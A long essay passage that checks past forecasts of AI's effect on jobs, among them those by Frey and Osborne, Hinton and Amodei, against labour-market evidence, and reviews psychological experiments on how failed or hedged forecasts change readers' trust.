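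The estimate's ten-year mark passed in 2023, when American employers had roughly 20 million more people on their payrolls than in 2013. That refutes the forecast many readers took from the estimate, though not the estimate itself, which was of what was technically possible. *Behind the headline number* tested the estimate more directly by checking whether occupations with high scores did worse between 2013 and 2018. The scores added nothing to older methods that classify jobs by how much routine work they involve. Five years is a short test of a forecast for ten or twenty, but a useful ranking should have shown some sign of being right by then.

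Osborne and Frey's experts had labelled waiting tables as impossible to automate, but their algorithm classified it as automatable. Osborne and Frey wrote that Eatsa, a restaurant chain without waiters, had "proven" the algorithm right. Eatsa closed its restaurants in 2019. The chain had shown that a restaurant could do without waiters, but most restaurants kept employing them.

Forecasters have both underestimated and overestimated how quickly driving would be automated. Frey and Osborne cite a 2004 book that described turning left across traffic as too complicated to program. In 2010, Google announced that it had built self-driving cars. Frey and Osborne then predicted that truck driving would soon be automated, but in 2026 people still drive nearly all American trucks.

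Frey and Osborne also underestimated how soon computers could do some kinds of office work. They expected jobs that required creativity or social intelligence to be safe for a decade or two, and gave persuasion as an example of something computers would not soon do. In its July 2026 report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites research in which additional training made AI models up to 51% more persuasive. Frey and Osborne had found that jobs with lower pay and less education were most at risk, whereas the panel reports that exposure to AI is now unusually concentrated in better-paid, higher-skilled work. A government that had used their 2013 ranking to decide whom to retrain might have moved people towards the jobs that AI affected next.

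### Hinton and the radiologists

Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, made a more specific forecast at a conference in Toronto in 2016. "People should stop training radiologists now," he said, because it was completely obvious that AI would outperform them within five years, or by 2021. He added that it might take ten years, or until 2026.

Demand for radiologists has grown. By 2025 the Mayo Clinic, one of the largest American hospital groups, employed 55% more of them than in 2016, according to the New York Times. Its radiology department also used AI widely. US hospitals offered a record number of radiology training places that year and still had trouble filling vacancies.

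AI did become good at reading some kinds of image, but most tools look for one condition at a time, and radiologists also have to choose which scans to do, talk to other doctors and take responsibility for the diagnosis. Hospitals also ordered more scans. Suppose AI cuts the time a radiologist spends on each scan by 30% and the number of scans rises by half. The amount of work for radiologists is then

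0.7 × 1.5 = 1.05 times what it was,

so the hospital needs slightly more of them even though each one works much faster.

Hinton told the New York Times in May 2025 that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. This is a fair defence of his view of the technology, but not of his 2016 advice, which was about how many radiologists would be needed. Training a radiologist in the United States takes about a decade, including medical school. If universities had followed the advice, hospitals would have been missing those doctors in the mid-2020s, when they were already short of staff. Saying that he was wrong only about the timing also removes the prediction's deadline, so no future number of radiologists could show that he was mistaken.

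### What Amodei forecast

In May 2025 Amodei told the news site Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. That period began in May 2026 and ends in May 2030, so it is too early to call the forecast wrong.

US unemployment was 4.2% in the month of the interview and 4.3% in January 2026. The American labour force has about 170 million people, so to reach even the lower end of the forecast from there, the number of unemployed would have to rise by

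170 million × (0.10 − 0.043) ≈ 10 million.

That is a very large increase, but it has happened quickly before, when the pandemic pushed unemployment to 14.8% in April 2020. The unemployment rate alone could not show whether Amodei had been right, because another pandemic or a financial crisis could raise it as much without AI.

The part about entry-level jobs is harder to score. No official statistic counts entry-level white-collar jobs, and a forecaster would have to decide whether a junior analyst with two years' experience holds one. The score also depends on whether the baseline is the number of these jobs in 2025 or the number employers would otherwise have offered in 2030. When Amodei recalled the forecast in a January 2026 essay, he wrote that AI could "displace" half of these jobs, which leaves open the possibility that the workers find other jobs.

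He gave no probability, as in his Senate testimony on biological weapons, so a missed forecast would not show that he had been wrong to say "could". A journalist in June 2030 would probably still call the forecast wrong.

Amodei could also be right about losing half of entry-level white-collar jobs but wrong about unemployment. Suppose, for illustration, that one American job in ten is entry-level and white-collar. About 163 million people have jobs, so losing half of these would put about 8 million people out of work. Even if all of them stayed unemployed and kept looking for work, unemployment would rise by less than five percentage points, to about 9%. For the unemployment forecast to be right as well, AI would also have to eliminate many jobs above entry level.

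### The payroll records of young workers

The best-known evidence that AI is already affecting jobs comes from Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen at Stanford University. They used monthly records of millions of workers from ADP, the largest American payroll company. They grouped occupations by exposure, the share of a job's tasks that AI could affect, and followed employment in each group from late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. To avoid attributing a company's own troubles to AI, they compared workers in more and less exposed jobs at the same firm.

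An August 2025 paper reported that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to their peers in less exposed work. Older workers in the same occupations had seen no such decline. A year later, the same researchers put the gap at 19%. The new paper's title includes both findings, beginning with "No Widespread Displacement" and then referring to the gap for young workers.

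A 19% gap does not mean that 19% of the jobs have gone. If employment in the exposed group falls by 11% while it grows by 10% in the comparison group, the ratio is

0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81,

which is also a gap of 19%. The size of the gap depends partly on how well other young people are doing, and an assessment that reported "a 19% fall in jobs" would be wrong in a way that anyone with the paper could demonstrate.

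The timing and age pattern of the decline are consistent with employers using AI for work they used to give beginners. The Stanford team also found the decline mainly in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, and less where they use it to learn or to check their own work. But the data cannot show why a company hired fewer people. Interest rates also rose sharply in 2022, and around the same time technology companies that had hired heavily during the pandemic began to cut back.

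### Remote work and other explanations

Remote work is a more interesting alternative explanation. Many of the occupations most exposed to AI, such as programming and customer service, can also be done from home. Beginners learn a lot from sitting near experienced colleagues. Natalia Emanuel, Emma Harrington and Amanda Pallais found that software engineers at a large company received more comments on their code when they sat in the same building as their teammates, and that the youngest and newest engineers benefited most. If remote work makes beginners slower to train, employers have a reason to prefer experienced people, and a comparison of occupations by exposure to AI would also reflect that preference.

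Brynjolfsson and his colleagues anticipated this objection and reported that the pattern also held in occupations that people cannot do from home. This is good evidence that remote work is not the whole explanation, but it doesn't show how much of the 19% is due to remote work in programming and similar jobs, which supply many of the most striking examples.

Unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 27 was 5.8% in early 2025, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. That was well above the rate for all workers, whereas in the past recent graduates had usually done better than the average worker. But researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland found that young graduates had been losing their advantage in finding work since about 2000, long before ChatGPT, so their difficulties are weak evidence about AI on their own. The Stanford comparison is stronger evidence because it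 contrasts young people in jobs exposed to AI with young people in other jobs.

Broader measures show very little effect from AI. In October 2025, researchers at Yale's Budget Lab reported no sign of unusual disruption after comparing how fast the American mix of occupations had changed since late 2022 with how fast it changed after the arrival of office computers and the internet. The Economic Innovation Group, a think tank in Washington, found that unemployment had risen less among the workers most exposed to AI than among the least exposed.

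### Why Denmark looks different

Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations in 2023 and 2024 and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. They compared people who had started using AI chatbots with people who had not, before and after the chatbots appeared. They found no effect on earnings or hours and could rule out an average effect of more than about 2%.

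The Danish and Stanford results conflict less than they seem to, because Humlum and Vestergaard mostly studied people who already had jobs, while the Stanford team found its effect among people starting out. If a company stops hiring beginners, the hours and pay of its existing staff need not change. The Danish surveys also ended in 2024, when AI systems were much less capable. However, according to the UN panel's summary, the Danish evidence shows near-zero effects on hiring too. If that holds for young Danes in exposed occupations, then AI's effects differ between the two countries, perhaps because of their labour laws, the structure of their technology industries or how quickly employers adopted AI.

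### How an age effect can coexist with a failed forecast

Suppose that the whole 19% gap is an actual loss of jobs and that AI caused all of it. Suppose also that people aged 22 to 25 hold 8% of American jobs and that a fifth of those are in the most exposed occupations. These shares are rough, but they are good enough to show the scale. The loss would amount to

0.08 × 0.20 × 0.19 ≈ 0.3% of all jobs.

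If everyone affected became unemployed, a national unemployment rate of 4.3% would rise to about 4.6%. The effect would be serious for the young people concerned, but economists would struggle to tell it from ordinary variation in the national rate, which is the figure Amodei chose.

The forecast could therefore prove completely wrong by May 2030 even if AI was making it much harder to start a career in programming or accounting. If an assessment had included the figure "10 to 20% unemployment", critics could easily dismiss the effect on young workers as part of the same false alarm. An assessor could just as easily make the opposite mistake by looking only at national unemployment in 2026, reporting that AI had not affected jobs, and missing the effect on young workers, for whom the evidence is strongest.

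Exposure, automation and employment differ because people make decisions at every step between them. AI may be able to do a task, but an employer has to find it cheaper and trust it enough to hand the task over. The employer may then use the time saved to sell more, as hospitals did with scans, or may let staff leave without replacing them, in which case nobody is dismissed but fewer applicants are hired.

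American farming lost most of its share of jobs without causing mass unemployment. Osborne and Frey point out that over 40% of American workers were in agriculture in 1900 and less than 2% are now, and they argue from this that 47% is not an outlandish figure. They are right, but the change in farming took most of a century, and farmers' children could move into other work as it appeared. Losing the same share of jobs within five years would be a disaster. An exposure figure without a time frame does not distinguish between a slow decline and a rapid one.

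Employers' explanations for layoffs are poor evidence of which step has been reached. The UN panel warns of "AI washing", in which companies exaggerate their use of AI, and says it is a particular problem with layoffs attributed to AI. A chief executive who blames AI sounds more forward-looking than one who admits to overhiring. Anyone who scores Amodei's forecast by adding up announcements would probably attribute too many layoffs to AI.

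### What the two international reports say

The two international assessments contain no numbers like Amodei's. Bengio and colleagues treat labour market effects as a systemic risk. They expect AI to automate many cognitive tasks and report that economists disagree about how many jobs will be lost and how many new ones will replace them. They have so far found no effect on overall employment, but some signs of lower demand for people early in their careers in certain exposed occupations, such as writing.

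That wording has held up well. It separates total employment from employment of the young, so it is consistent with both the larger gap that the Stanford team reported six months later and the absence of mass unemployment. The statement about overall employment could go out of date quickly, but a rise in unemployment in 2027 would not show that it had been wrong in February 2026. Such a rise would damage its credibility only if readers had taken "no effect so far" as a forecast.

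The UN panel's report is broader and less consistent. The panel opens by describing AI as the first technology to affect cognitive and creative work "massively", and as one that can "industrialize cognitive work at scale", but its chapter on the economy calls the early evidence mixed and dependent on institutions. A critic could quote the opening to contradict the chapter. The panel also cites the Stanford and Danish results as evidence about productivity, although both are about employment. Productivity can rise while employment stays the same, so the two studies don't show whether AI is making workers more productive.

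The panel's treatment of the future is better. Its forecasts range from a productivity gain of less than 1% over ten years to full automation, in which output rises tenfold and wages fall sharply. The panel labels the second a scenario and says that about 80% of tasks would have to be automated first. It also reports a survey of economists, AI researchers and others, who disagreed mostly about how labour markets would absorb a given amount of AI progress and much less about how fast AI would advance. This is useful to a labour ministry because it means that even a perfect forecast of AI capabilities would leave most of the uncertainty about jobs.

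The panel generally advises thinking about tasks, new kinds of work and job quality "rather than simple displacement". This is sensible economics, but it could look complacent if displacement turned out to be large. To support the advice, the panel says that new jobs have historically "dominated", citing a figure that appears in two different forms.

### From 1940 to 1945

The panel writes in its chapter on the economy that roughly 60% of US employment in 2018 was in jobs that did not exist in 1940. The executive summary gives this as "over 60% of jobs in 2018 compared to 1945 are new". The summary's version starts five years later, changes "roughly" to "over" and leaves out the United States, so the figure appears to describe the whole world.

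The chapter cites *New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024), which linked eight decades of new American job titles to census records. The study begins in 1940 and the US census takes place every ten years, so the summary's year, 1945, is wrong because there was no census that year to compare with. "Over 60%" has a better source, since a task force at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used nearly the same words to describe the research in 2020. The table shows how the figure changed.

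| Source | Share | Of what | New since |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT (2020) | More than 60% | Jobs done in 2018 | 1940 |
| Axios' *The robo-job apocalypse is being delayed* (2020) | 63% | Jobs in 2018 | 1940 |
| Autor, Salomons and Seegmiller (2021), in *New Frontiers*, an early draft | The majority | Current US employment | 1940 |
| UN panel, chapter on the economy | Roughly 60% | US employment in 2018 | 1940 |
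| UN panel, executive summary | Over 60% | Jobs in 2018, no country given | 1945 |

The mistake does far less damage than the change from 2350 to 2035 did to the glacier forecast, because a starting year of 1945 barely alters the argument. The summary's omission of the country matters more. Two-thirds of the world's workers live in developing economies, and the panel warns in the same chapter that policy based on American and European evidence may not suit them. A minister in one of those countries who read only the summary could not tell that the figure came from the United States.

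Many officials will read only the summary. When the panel launched the report in July 2026, its web page offered the executive summary in all six official UN languages but the full text only in English and French. Readers of the Arabic, Chinese, Russian or Spanish summary would have had to check the figure in another language. David Autor, an MIT economist and the study's first author, would presumably have spotted the wrong year at once. Bengio and colleagues list him among the informal reviewers of their February report.

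The panel's account of productivity contains a similar slip. In the main text, the median forecast is that AI will add about 1.2 percentage points a year to productivity growth by 2030, but a footnote gives the same 1.2% as total productivity growth. Productivity usually grows somewhat even without new AI, so if the footnote is right, the main text's figure includes growth that would have happened anyway.

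Even the correct version of the figure for new jobs supports less than the panel needs. Imagine an economy with 100 workers in 1940 that loses 70 of its jobs and creates 45 new ones. In 2018 it has 75 jobs, of which

45 ÷ 75 = 60%

are new, although employment has fallen by a quarter. American employment in fact grew enormously over the period, and the MIT task force showed that separately. But the 60% cannot by itself show that new jobs outnumbered lost ones. It also covers 78 years, which is little comfort to someone of 23 who cannot find a first job this year.

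Autor and colleagues are less reassuring than the panel's use of their work suggests. They found that over the past four decades automation had reduced demand for labour more strongly than before, while technologies that create new work had not raised demand correspondingly more. The panel does say that new jobs depend on investment in skills, infrastructure and labour-market institutions, but it left out this finding, from which governments could have learned why that investment matters.

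## Experiments on how a missed forecast affects trust

Readers don't necessarily stop trusting forecasters after a failed forecast, even if critics quote it for years. Psychologists have tested this by showing people a forecast, telling them what happened and asking how much they still trusted the forecaster. A miss usually reduced trust somewhat, by an amount that depended on the forecast's wording. For improbable events, the wording that preserved the most trust after a miss led to the least trust when the forecast came true.

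### When an "unlikely" event happens

*When Unlikely Outcomes Occur* (Jenkins, Harris and Lark, 2018) reports three online experiments. In the first, people read that a volcano was erupting and that a volcanologist thought it unlikely that the lava would travel 3.5 kilometres. They rated, from 1 to 5, how knowledgeable she seemed and how much they trusted her to give complete and unbiased information. They then learned that the lava had travelled further than 3.5 kilometres, and rated her again. The researchers averaged the knowledge and trust ratings into a credibility score and measured how much it fell.

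Each participant saw only one wording. The other two experiments used the same procedure with a flood or a forest fire.

| Participants | Wordings compared | Loss of credibility after the event happened |
|---|---|---|
| 291 | "Unlikely"; "20% likelihood"; "unlikely (20% likelihood)"; "20% likelihood (unlikely)" | Largest for the word alone, smallest for the number alone |
| 243 | "Unlikely"; "20% likelihood"; "10–30% likelihood" | Largest for the word; no significant difference between the numbers |
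| 246 | "20% likelihood"; "15–25% likelihood"; "10–30% likelihood" | No significant difference |

In the first experiment, the wording accounted for about 8% of the variation in how much credibility the expert lost, and 22% of the variation in how correct people thought the prediction was. Printing both the word and the number, a common compromise, gave little protection when the word came first. "Unlikely (20% likelihood)" did significantly worse than "20% likelihood" alone.

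Jenkins and colleagues had expected a range to survive a miss better than a single figure, because it admits more uncertainty. They cite an earlier study by Dieckmann, Mauro and Slovic in which this did happen. After a terrorist attack, people blamed a forecaster less if he had given a range of probabilities. The newer experiments don't rule out a modest benefit of this kind. With about 80 people for each wording, researchers have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is around 0.45 standard deviations or more. (A standard deviation measures how widely individual scores spread around the average.)

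The experiments give less reason to think that people ignore a forecaster after a miss. In the volcano experiment, participants said whether a nearby city should evacuate, and answered again when the volcanologist issued the same forecast two years later. Their average answer moved from 2.67 to 2.06, closer to 1, which meant that the city should definitely evacuate that day. In the flood and fire experiments, people were willing to pay roughly £85 to £190 more for home insurance after the miss. The simplest explanation is that the disaster had frightened them and the payments were hypothetical. Still, they took the danger more seriously even though they thought less of the expert, so a fall in credibility ratings may exaggerate how much influence a forecaster loses.

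Some loss of trust is also reasonable. Suppose a reader thinks a volcanologist is equally likely to be good or poor at her job. When a good one says 20%, the event happens 20% of the time, and when a poor one says 20%, it happens half the time. After one such event, the probability that she is good falls from 50% to

0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.5) ≈ 29%.

If the reader had been 95% sure of her from long experience, the same event would reduce that only to

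(0.95 × 0.2) ÷ (0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.5) ≈ 88%.

The participants had never heard of the volcanologist, so their ratings probably overstate how much trust an organization with a long, good record would lose after a single miss. The two international AI assessments don't have such a record yet, so they are closer to her position than to that of an established weather service.

### Wording that points towards or away from the event

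"Unlikely" and "a small chance" can describe the same probability, but "unlikely" draws attention to the event not happening, while "a small chance" draws attention to it happening. Psychologists call this directionality. It could explain why forecasters lose so much trust when they call an event "unlikely" and it then happens, since they seem to have told people to expect the opposite.

Jenkins and Harris (2018), in the poster *Maintaining credibility when communicating uncertainty*, tested how a missed flood forecast affected trust in 436 people. They chose pairs of phrases that people in pilot studies had translated into similar probabilities, then told participants that the less probable outcome had occurred.

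| What happened | Phrase pointing towards that outcome | Phrase pointing away from it |
|---|---|---|
| An improbable flood reached the stated distance | "Small chance" (30.5%) | "Doubtful" (25%) |
| A probable flood did not reach it | "Not entirely definite" (70%) | "Good chance" (80%) |

When a likely flood did not happen, forecasters who had said there was a "good chance" of it lost more credibility than those who had said it was "not entirely definite". When an unlikely flood did happen, the choice between "small chance" and "doubtful" made no significant difference to credibility, though participants thought "doubtful" was less correct.

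The phrases in each pair were not perfectly matched, which weakens the result. The pilot participants' translations imply that an event with a "good chance" fails to happen 20% of the time and one that is "not entirely definite" fails to happen 30% of the time. "Good chance" was therefore the worse forecast of a flood that did not come, and deserved a somewhat lower rating regardless of its direction. In the version published in 2020, Jenkins and Harris report two experiments and find the same effect when the more probable outcome occurred, which makes directionality a more convincing explanation.

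Other psychologists used forecasts that came true as well as forecasts that missed. In their larger experiment, 601 American and Canadian adults imagined consulting a financial adviser about a stock. The adviser called a substantial rise "unlikely" or "likely", or gave it "about a 25% chance" or "about a 75% chance". Participants read that they had followed the forecast and become richer or poorer as a result. They rated the forecast's accuracy, how much credit or blame the adviser deserved, and how far they would trust him in future.

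| Forecast | Outcome | Wording that left the adviser more credible |
|---|---|---|
| Low probability | The stock rose (a miss) | The number, by 0.80 standard deviations |
| Low probability | The stock did not rise (a success) | The word, by 0.46 standard deviations |
| High probability | Either | No significant difference |

A smaller experiment with 258 people showed the same pattern. Whether a forecast came true mattered more than how it was worded. In the larger experiment, advisers whose forecasts missed scored about 2.9 points lower on a ten-point scale than advisers whose forecasts came true.

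Numbers are therefore not always the safer choice. If the adviser is well calibrated, a stock to which he gives a 25% chance will rise a quarter of the time. Averaged over many such forecasts, the advantage of the number would be

0.25 × 0.80 − 0.75 × 0.46 ≈ −0.15 standard deviations,

so the word would do slightly better. The number wins only if credibility after a miss matters at least 1.7 times as much as credibility after a success. For a public assessment it probably does, because critics and journalists will quote the misses and hardly anyone writes about an improbable event that did not happen.

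After a miss, numbers have shown an advantage over words only for events the forecaster thought improbable. *Maintaining Credibility When Communicating Uncertainty*, an earlier conference paper by Jenkins, Harris and Lark (2017), found the same limit. In AI assessments, the closest match would be a forecast that a biological attack is unlikely in a given year, followed by an attack. The claim about the Himalayan glaciers was different because it said something would very probably happen by a stated date. Replacing "very likely" with "90%" would make such a claim clearer, but these experiments give no reason to expect readers to be more forgiving if it failed.

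Dhami and Mandel, in *Communicating uncertainty using words and numbers*, argue that probability words can help forecasters save face. A forecaster who wrote "unlikely" can say afterwards that she meant something like 40%. The experiments didn't test that excuse, but they showed that "unlikely" without an explanation made a bad first impression when the event happened.

The stock experiment also suggests that people judge a forecast as if it were advice. The adviser never told anyone whether to buy, but his credibility depended strongly on how clearly he had seemed to recommend something and whether following it had paid off. Once the researchers accounted for this, the distance between his stated probability and the outcome made almost no difference. The researchers had told participants that they had gained or lost money by acting on the forecast, which would encourage this way of judging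 it. But a minister who has spent money preparing for an event that never happened is in much the same position, even if the assessment contained no recommendations.

### Forecasters with a record of misses

People who use weather forecasts see them succeed and fail many times, so they can learn how reliable a forecaster is. Susan Joslyn and Jared LeClerc, psychologists at the University of Washington, reproduced this repeated experience in the laboratory. Participants played the manager of a road maintenance company. For each night, they read a forecast of the lowest temperature and decided whether to pay to salt the roads or risk a large penalty if the roads froze.

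In three experiments by Joslyn and LeClerc (2012), some participants saw only a predicted temperature, while others also saw how uncertain it was. Participants trusted the forecasts less, and salted the roads less often, when the predicted temperatures were less accurate. Stating the uncertainty weakened this effect and led to better decisions overall. In his doctoral dissertation, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014), LeClerc repeatedly found the same improvement in decisions across a wider set of weather and climate tasks, although some ways of expressing uncertainty worked better than others.

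LeClerc and Joslyn (2011), in *The Effects of the Use of Uncertainty Estimates on Weather-Related Decision-Making*, suggested one possible reason. A forecast may seem more correct if the weather falls within the range it gave. If the temperature turns out to be 1 °C, a forecast of −2 °C looks wrong unless it included a range from −5 °C to 2 °C.

This result and the finding by Jenkins and colleagues that ranges did no better than single numbers involve different kinds of range, so they need not conflict. Readers can check whether a temperature range contained the actual temperature, but they can't check a probability range such as 10–30% against a single flood, which either reaches the house or doesn't. An AI assessment could use either kind. "AI will complete tasks of between 50 and 350 hours by the end of 2027" gives a range of outcomes, and readers could see at the end of 2027 whether the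 result fell inside it. They couldn't check "There is a 10–30% chance of a 350-hour task by then" in the same way.

In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), participants received advice on when to salt the roads, and some received more false alarms than others. Those who received more false alarms trusted the advice less and made worse decisions. Slightly reducing the number of false alarms had no significant effect on how often people followed the advice, but adding a probability to the forecast improved both compliance and decisions. If this carries over to AI, assessors would gain little trust by leaving out one or two of their more speculative warnings, and rather more by saying how probable each one is.

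Forecasters who learn something new must either revise their forecast and seem inconsistent or keep it and risk being wrong. Jessica Burgeno, also at the University of Washington, compared how inconsistency and inaccuracy affect trust in four experiments for her dissertation. Participants read a sequence of snowfall forecasts and decided whether to close schools. Changing the forecast reduced trust, but an inaccurate forecast reduced it more. This result is somewhat reassuring for forecasters of AI timelines, who were mocked for moving their dates. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the weather shows within days whether a revision was justified, while a revised date for general AI may go untested for years.

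### Stating uncertainty before anyone knows the outcome

Most readers have to decide whether to trust an assessment long before they know how its forecasts turned out. A forecaster who admits uncertainty to guard against a later miss might lose readers' trust immediately.

van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, found little sign of this. They ran five experiments with 5,780 people, one of them on the BBC News website. Participants read a statistic on a subject such as unemployment or migration, either alone, with a numerical range, or with a sentence saying that the true figure might be higher or lower. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the number and in its source fell only slightly, and mostly when they had read the sentence. AI Impacts' *Paper Summary*, by a group that researches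 the future of AI, concludes that expressing uncertainty in numbers to the public "is fine".

People may expect more doubt about the future than about statistics on the present. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2021) extended earlier research to COVID-19, and its first study included 10,519 people in several countries. Giving a numerical range slightly lowered trust in the figure but had no effect on trust in the source. A later study found much the same for estimates of future figures. None of these participants learned whether the estimates had been right.

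Howe, MacInnis and colleagues (2019), in *Acknowledging uncertainty impacts public acceptance of climate scientists’ predictions*, found that including a range in a prediction can increase trust. A nationally representative sample of 1,174 Americans read a prediction of sea level rise over the next 100 years. One version gave only an estimate of about 4 feet, and another added that the rise could be as little as 1 foot or as much as 7. According to Stanford University's *Stanford research shows how uncertainty in scientific predictions can help and harm* (2019), the share of people who reported high trust in scientists was 7.9 percentage points higher with the range. Giving the worst case without the best case did not have this benefit.

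Half the participants also read that storm surges could make the effects worse "in unpredictable ways". This sentence removed the benefit of the range and left the share with high trust 4.9 percentage points lower than among people who read only the single estimate. The results did not depend on education or political party. *Can acknowledging uncertainty make scientists more persuasive?*, an account of the study for other researchers, concludes that scientists should not treat all forms of uncertainty as equivalent.

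The sizes of these effects are less certain than they appear when reported to a decimal place. The study tested three versions of the prediction, each with and without the storm-surge sentence, which gives six groups of about 196 people if the groups were equal. A simple comparison between two groups of that size has a margin of error of up to about 10 percentage points, which is larger than either effect. A fuller analysis can narrow the margin, but the study is better evidence for the direction of the effects than for their size.

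If the storm-surge effect is real, it is a problem for AI assessors, because nobody can yet quantify many of the future risks they assess. Leaving out an important uncertainty might win them some trust now but lose them more later. In 2020, Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner, political scientists at Cornell University, found evidence of this trade-off in five survey experiments on COVID-19 models with more than 6,000 Americans. Emphasising uncertainty in the projections reduced trust in science in some contexts. Playing down the uncertainty increased support at first, but when the projections then changed, the gain shrank or trust fell.

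Across these experiments, people seem to accept uncertainty when an expert can put limits on it, and to be more doubtful when the expert cannot or when the uncertainty becomes the main message. Van der Bles and colleagues mostly added a narrow range to an official statistic, so readers could see that the statisticians knew how far wrong they might be, while participants in the storm-surge experiment read that scientists did not know. Kreps and Kriner drew attention to the uncertainty of models that politicians were already arguing about. This explanation reconciles the results, but no single experiment has varied all these things together.

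### How readers interpret probability words

How surprised people are by a miss also depends on what they thought the forecast meant. In 2009 the psychologist David Budescu and two colleagues published an experiment in which people read sentences from IPCC reports and estimated the probabilities the sentences were meant to convey. Their estimates were closer to 50% than the IPCC's official scale, so a finding the panel called "very likely" sounded less certain than intended. Their interpretations also varied with their views on climate change. A larger study led by Budescu in 2014 found the same tendency in 24 countries. In both studies, people came closer to the intended meaning when the numerical range appeared beside the word.

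In the stock experiment, people translated "likely" as 63% on average and "unlikely" as 48%, which hardly distinguishes the two. Jenkins and colleagues describe a task in which people see a chart of past flood distances and complete the sentence "It is unlikely that the floodwater will extend __ km". They tend to choose a distance greater than any on the chart, as if "unlikely" meant that something had never happened. So "unlikely" can apparently mean nearly even odds when people give a probability and nearly impossible when they think of an example.

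A reader who takes "very likely" to mean 70% may prepare too little for an event that has a 95% chance of happening, though a miss won't surprise them much. Readers will feel misled if they take "unlikely" to mean "impossible" and the event then occurs. Putting a number beside the word seems to help people understand the forecast, even though it did little for the volcanologist's credibility when the number came after the word. Dhami and Mandel add that a numerical range does not make a probability word precise, so two careful readers of "likely (66–100%)" could still have quite different probabilities in mind.

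### From one forecast to a whole report

None of the experiments measured whether a missed forecast made readers distrust the rest of a report. Participants usually rated a single source on a single subject, whereas an assessment contains dozens of findings by different specialists. Ratings of a volcanologist's knowledge after an unexpected lava flow are very weak evidence of whether people would also stop believing her about earthquakes.

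Hardly any of the experiments included critics of the forecast. After a real miss, critics interpret the error, choose which words to quote and repeat them. Kreps and Kriner did include political criticism of COVID-19 models, and found that criticism from Democratic politicians damaged trust more than criticism from Republicans. This may be because people expected Democrats to defend the scientists. If so, an AI assessment might lose more trust when a sympathetic researcher calls a forecast careless than when a think tank that had always opposed the project does.

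The participants were mostly members of the public, and many took part online for a small payment. Officials who use assessments have more time, expert staff and sometimes a political interest in believing or dismissing what they read. Full Fact (2020), a British fact-checking charity, reviewed evidence on communicating uncertainty about unemployment, migration and climate change. It called its conclusions tentative because most such research used British or American audiences. The two international AI reports have a much wider readership.

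*Apocalypse now?* (2021) comes closest to the problem of repeated public failures, though it is not an experiment. David Rode and Paul Fischbeck of Carnegie Mellon University collected 79 predictions of climate catastrophe made since about 1970. By the end of 2020, the dates of 48 had passed without the catastrophe. Rode and Fischbeck argue that such failures make the public less willing to believe climate scientists, especially when the forecasters admitted no uncertainty. The weather experiments on false alarms make this plausible, but in the salting task a single source was repeatedly wrong, whereas the 79 predictions came from many people, some of them not scientists. Rode and Fischbeck did not measure whether the public blames one forecaster for another's mistakes.

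None of these studies tested a failed forecast about AI. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi studied AI warnings in three experiments published in 2025, with 10,800 participants. Headlines about catastrophic risks made people more concerned about those risks without making them less concerned about present harms such as bias. This is evidence against the objection that such warnings distract the public, but the participants never learned that a warning had proved wrong.

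The missing experiment, on whether one failed forecast lowers trust in the rest of an AI assessment, would not be difficult to run. Participants could read a ten-point summary of an assessment, later learn that one of its forecasts had failed, with or without a critic's comment, and then rate their trust in the other nine points. Researchers would need about 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in trust of 0.2 standard deviations. They could also vary whether the failed forecast was too high or too low, to see whether understating a risk reduces trust as much as overstating it.

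## How to word a forecast that may turn out wrong

Assessors could avoid missed forecasts by publishing only statements that no event could contradict. The IPCC came close to this in 2007, in the same volume as the glacier date. The InterAcademy Council examined 71 conclusions about future impacts in the volume's Summary for Policymakers. Many gave neither a period nor the climate conditions under which they would hold. For example, the Summary for Policymakers assigned "very high confidence" to the conclusion that nearly all European regions would be "negatively affected by some future impacts of climate change". One bad harvest in each region, at any time, would make that true.

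They also had "high confidence" that heatwaves would pose greater health risks and peatland fires would become more frequent in Central and Eastern Europe, but did not say when or after how much warming. "High confidence" then meant about an 8 in 10 chance of being correct. The Council remarked that such an imprecise statement could well have an 80% chance of being true "under some set of circumstances". The label gave readers the false impression of a substantive finding.

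A date and a number don't necessarily make a statement testable. The same summary stated with high confidence that in some African countries, yields from rain-fed agriculture "could be reduced by up to 50% by 2020". The Council found little evidence for this widely quoted claim, and noted that the words "up to" arguably made it certain to be true. Critics could quote it as a failed prediction of halved harvests, even though no harvest could have tested it.

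### What governments lose without dates and numbers

Suppose a labour ministry could spend £10 million on a retraining scheme that would save £50 million if a certain industry shed many jobs within five years, and nothing otherwise. The scheme is worth paying for if the probability of those losses is above

10 ÷ 50 = 20%.

If assessors write only that the industry "may" shed jobs, they could mean a probability of 2% or 90%, which doesn't help the ministry decide. The date matters as much as the probability, because the scheme would be wasted if the losses came in 15 years. Leaving out both protects assessors from embarrassment, but ministry officials then have to make their own forecast with less expertise, and nobody can learn from the results whether the assessors' judgment is any good.

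The 2026 International AI Safety Report (Bengio et al.) takes more risk by adding more specific scenarios and forecasts to help policymakers understand the range of possible outcomes. Some of the forecasts went out of date within months, but they were specific enough for readers to see by how much.

### The IPCC's 2010 guidance and how authors use it

The Council recommended that IPCC authors give probabilities only for well-defined outcomes with sufficient evidence, and that they say whether each probability comes from measurements, models or expert judgment. Mastrandrea and colleagues took up these recommendations in the guidance they completed later that year, and asked authors to be only as precise as their knowledge allows.

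| What the authors know about a quantity | What they should report |
|---|---|
| Not even whether it will rise or fall | The evidence and the level of agreement, and what would push it each way |
| Its direction but not its size | Their confidence, if they can judge it |
| Its order of magnitude | Their confidence in the estimate and in any assumption that strongly affects it |
| A range | The probability that the true value lies in the range, if they can judge it |
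| The probability of an event | That probability, if they have high confidence in it |
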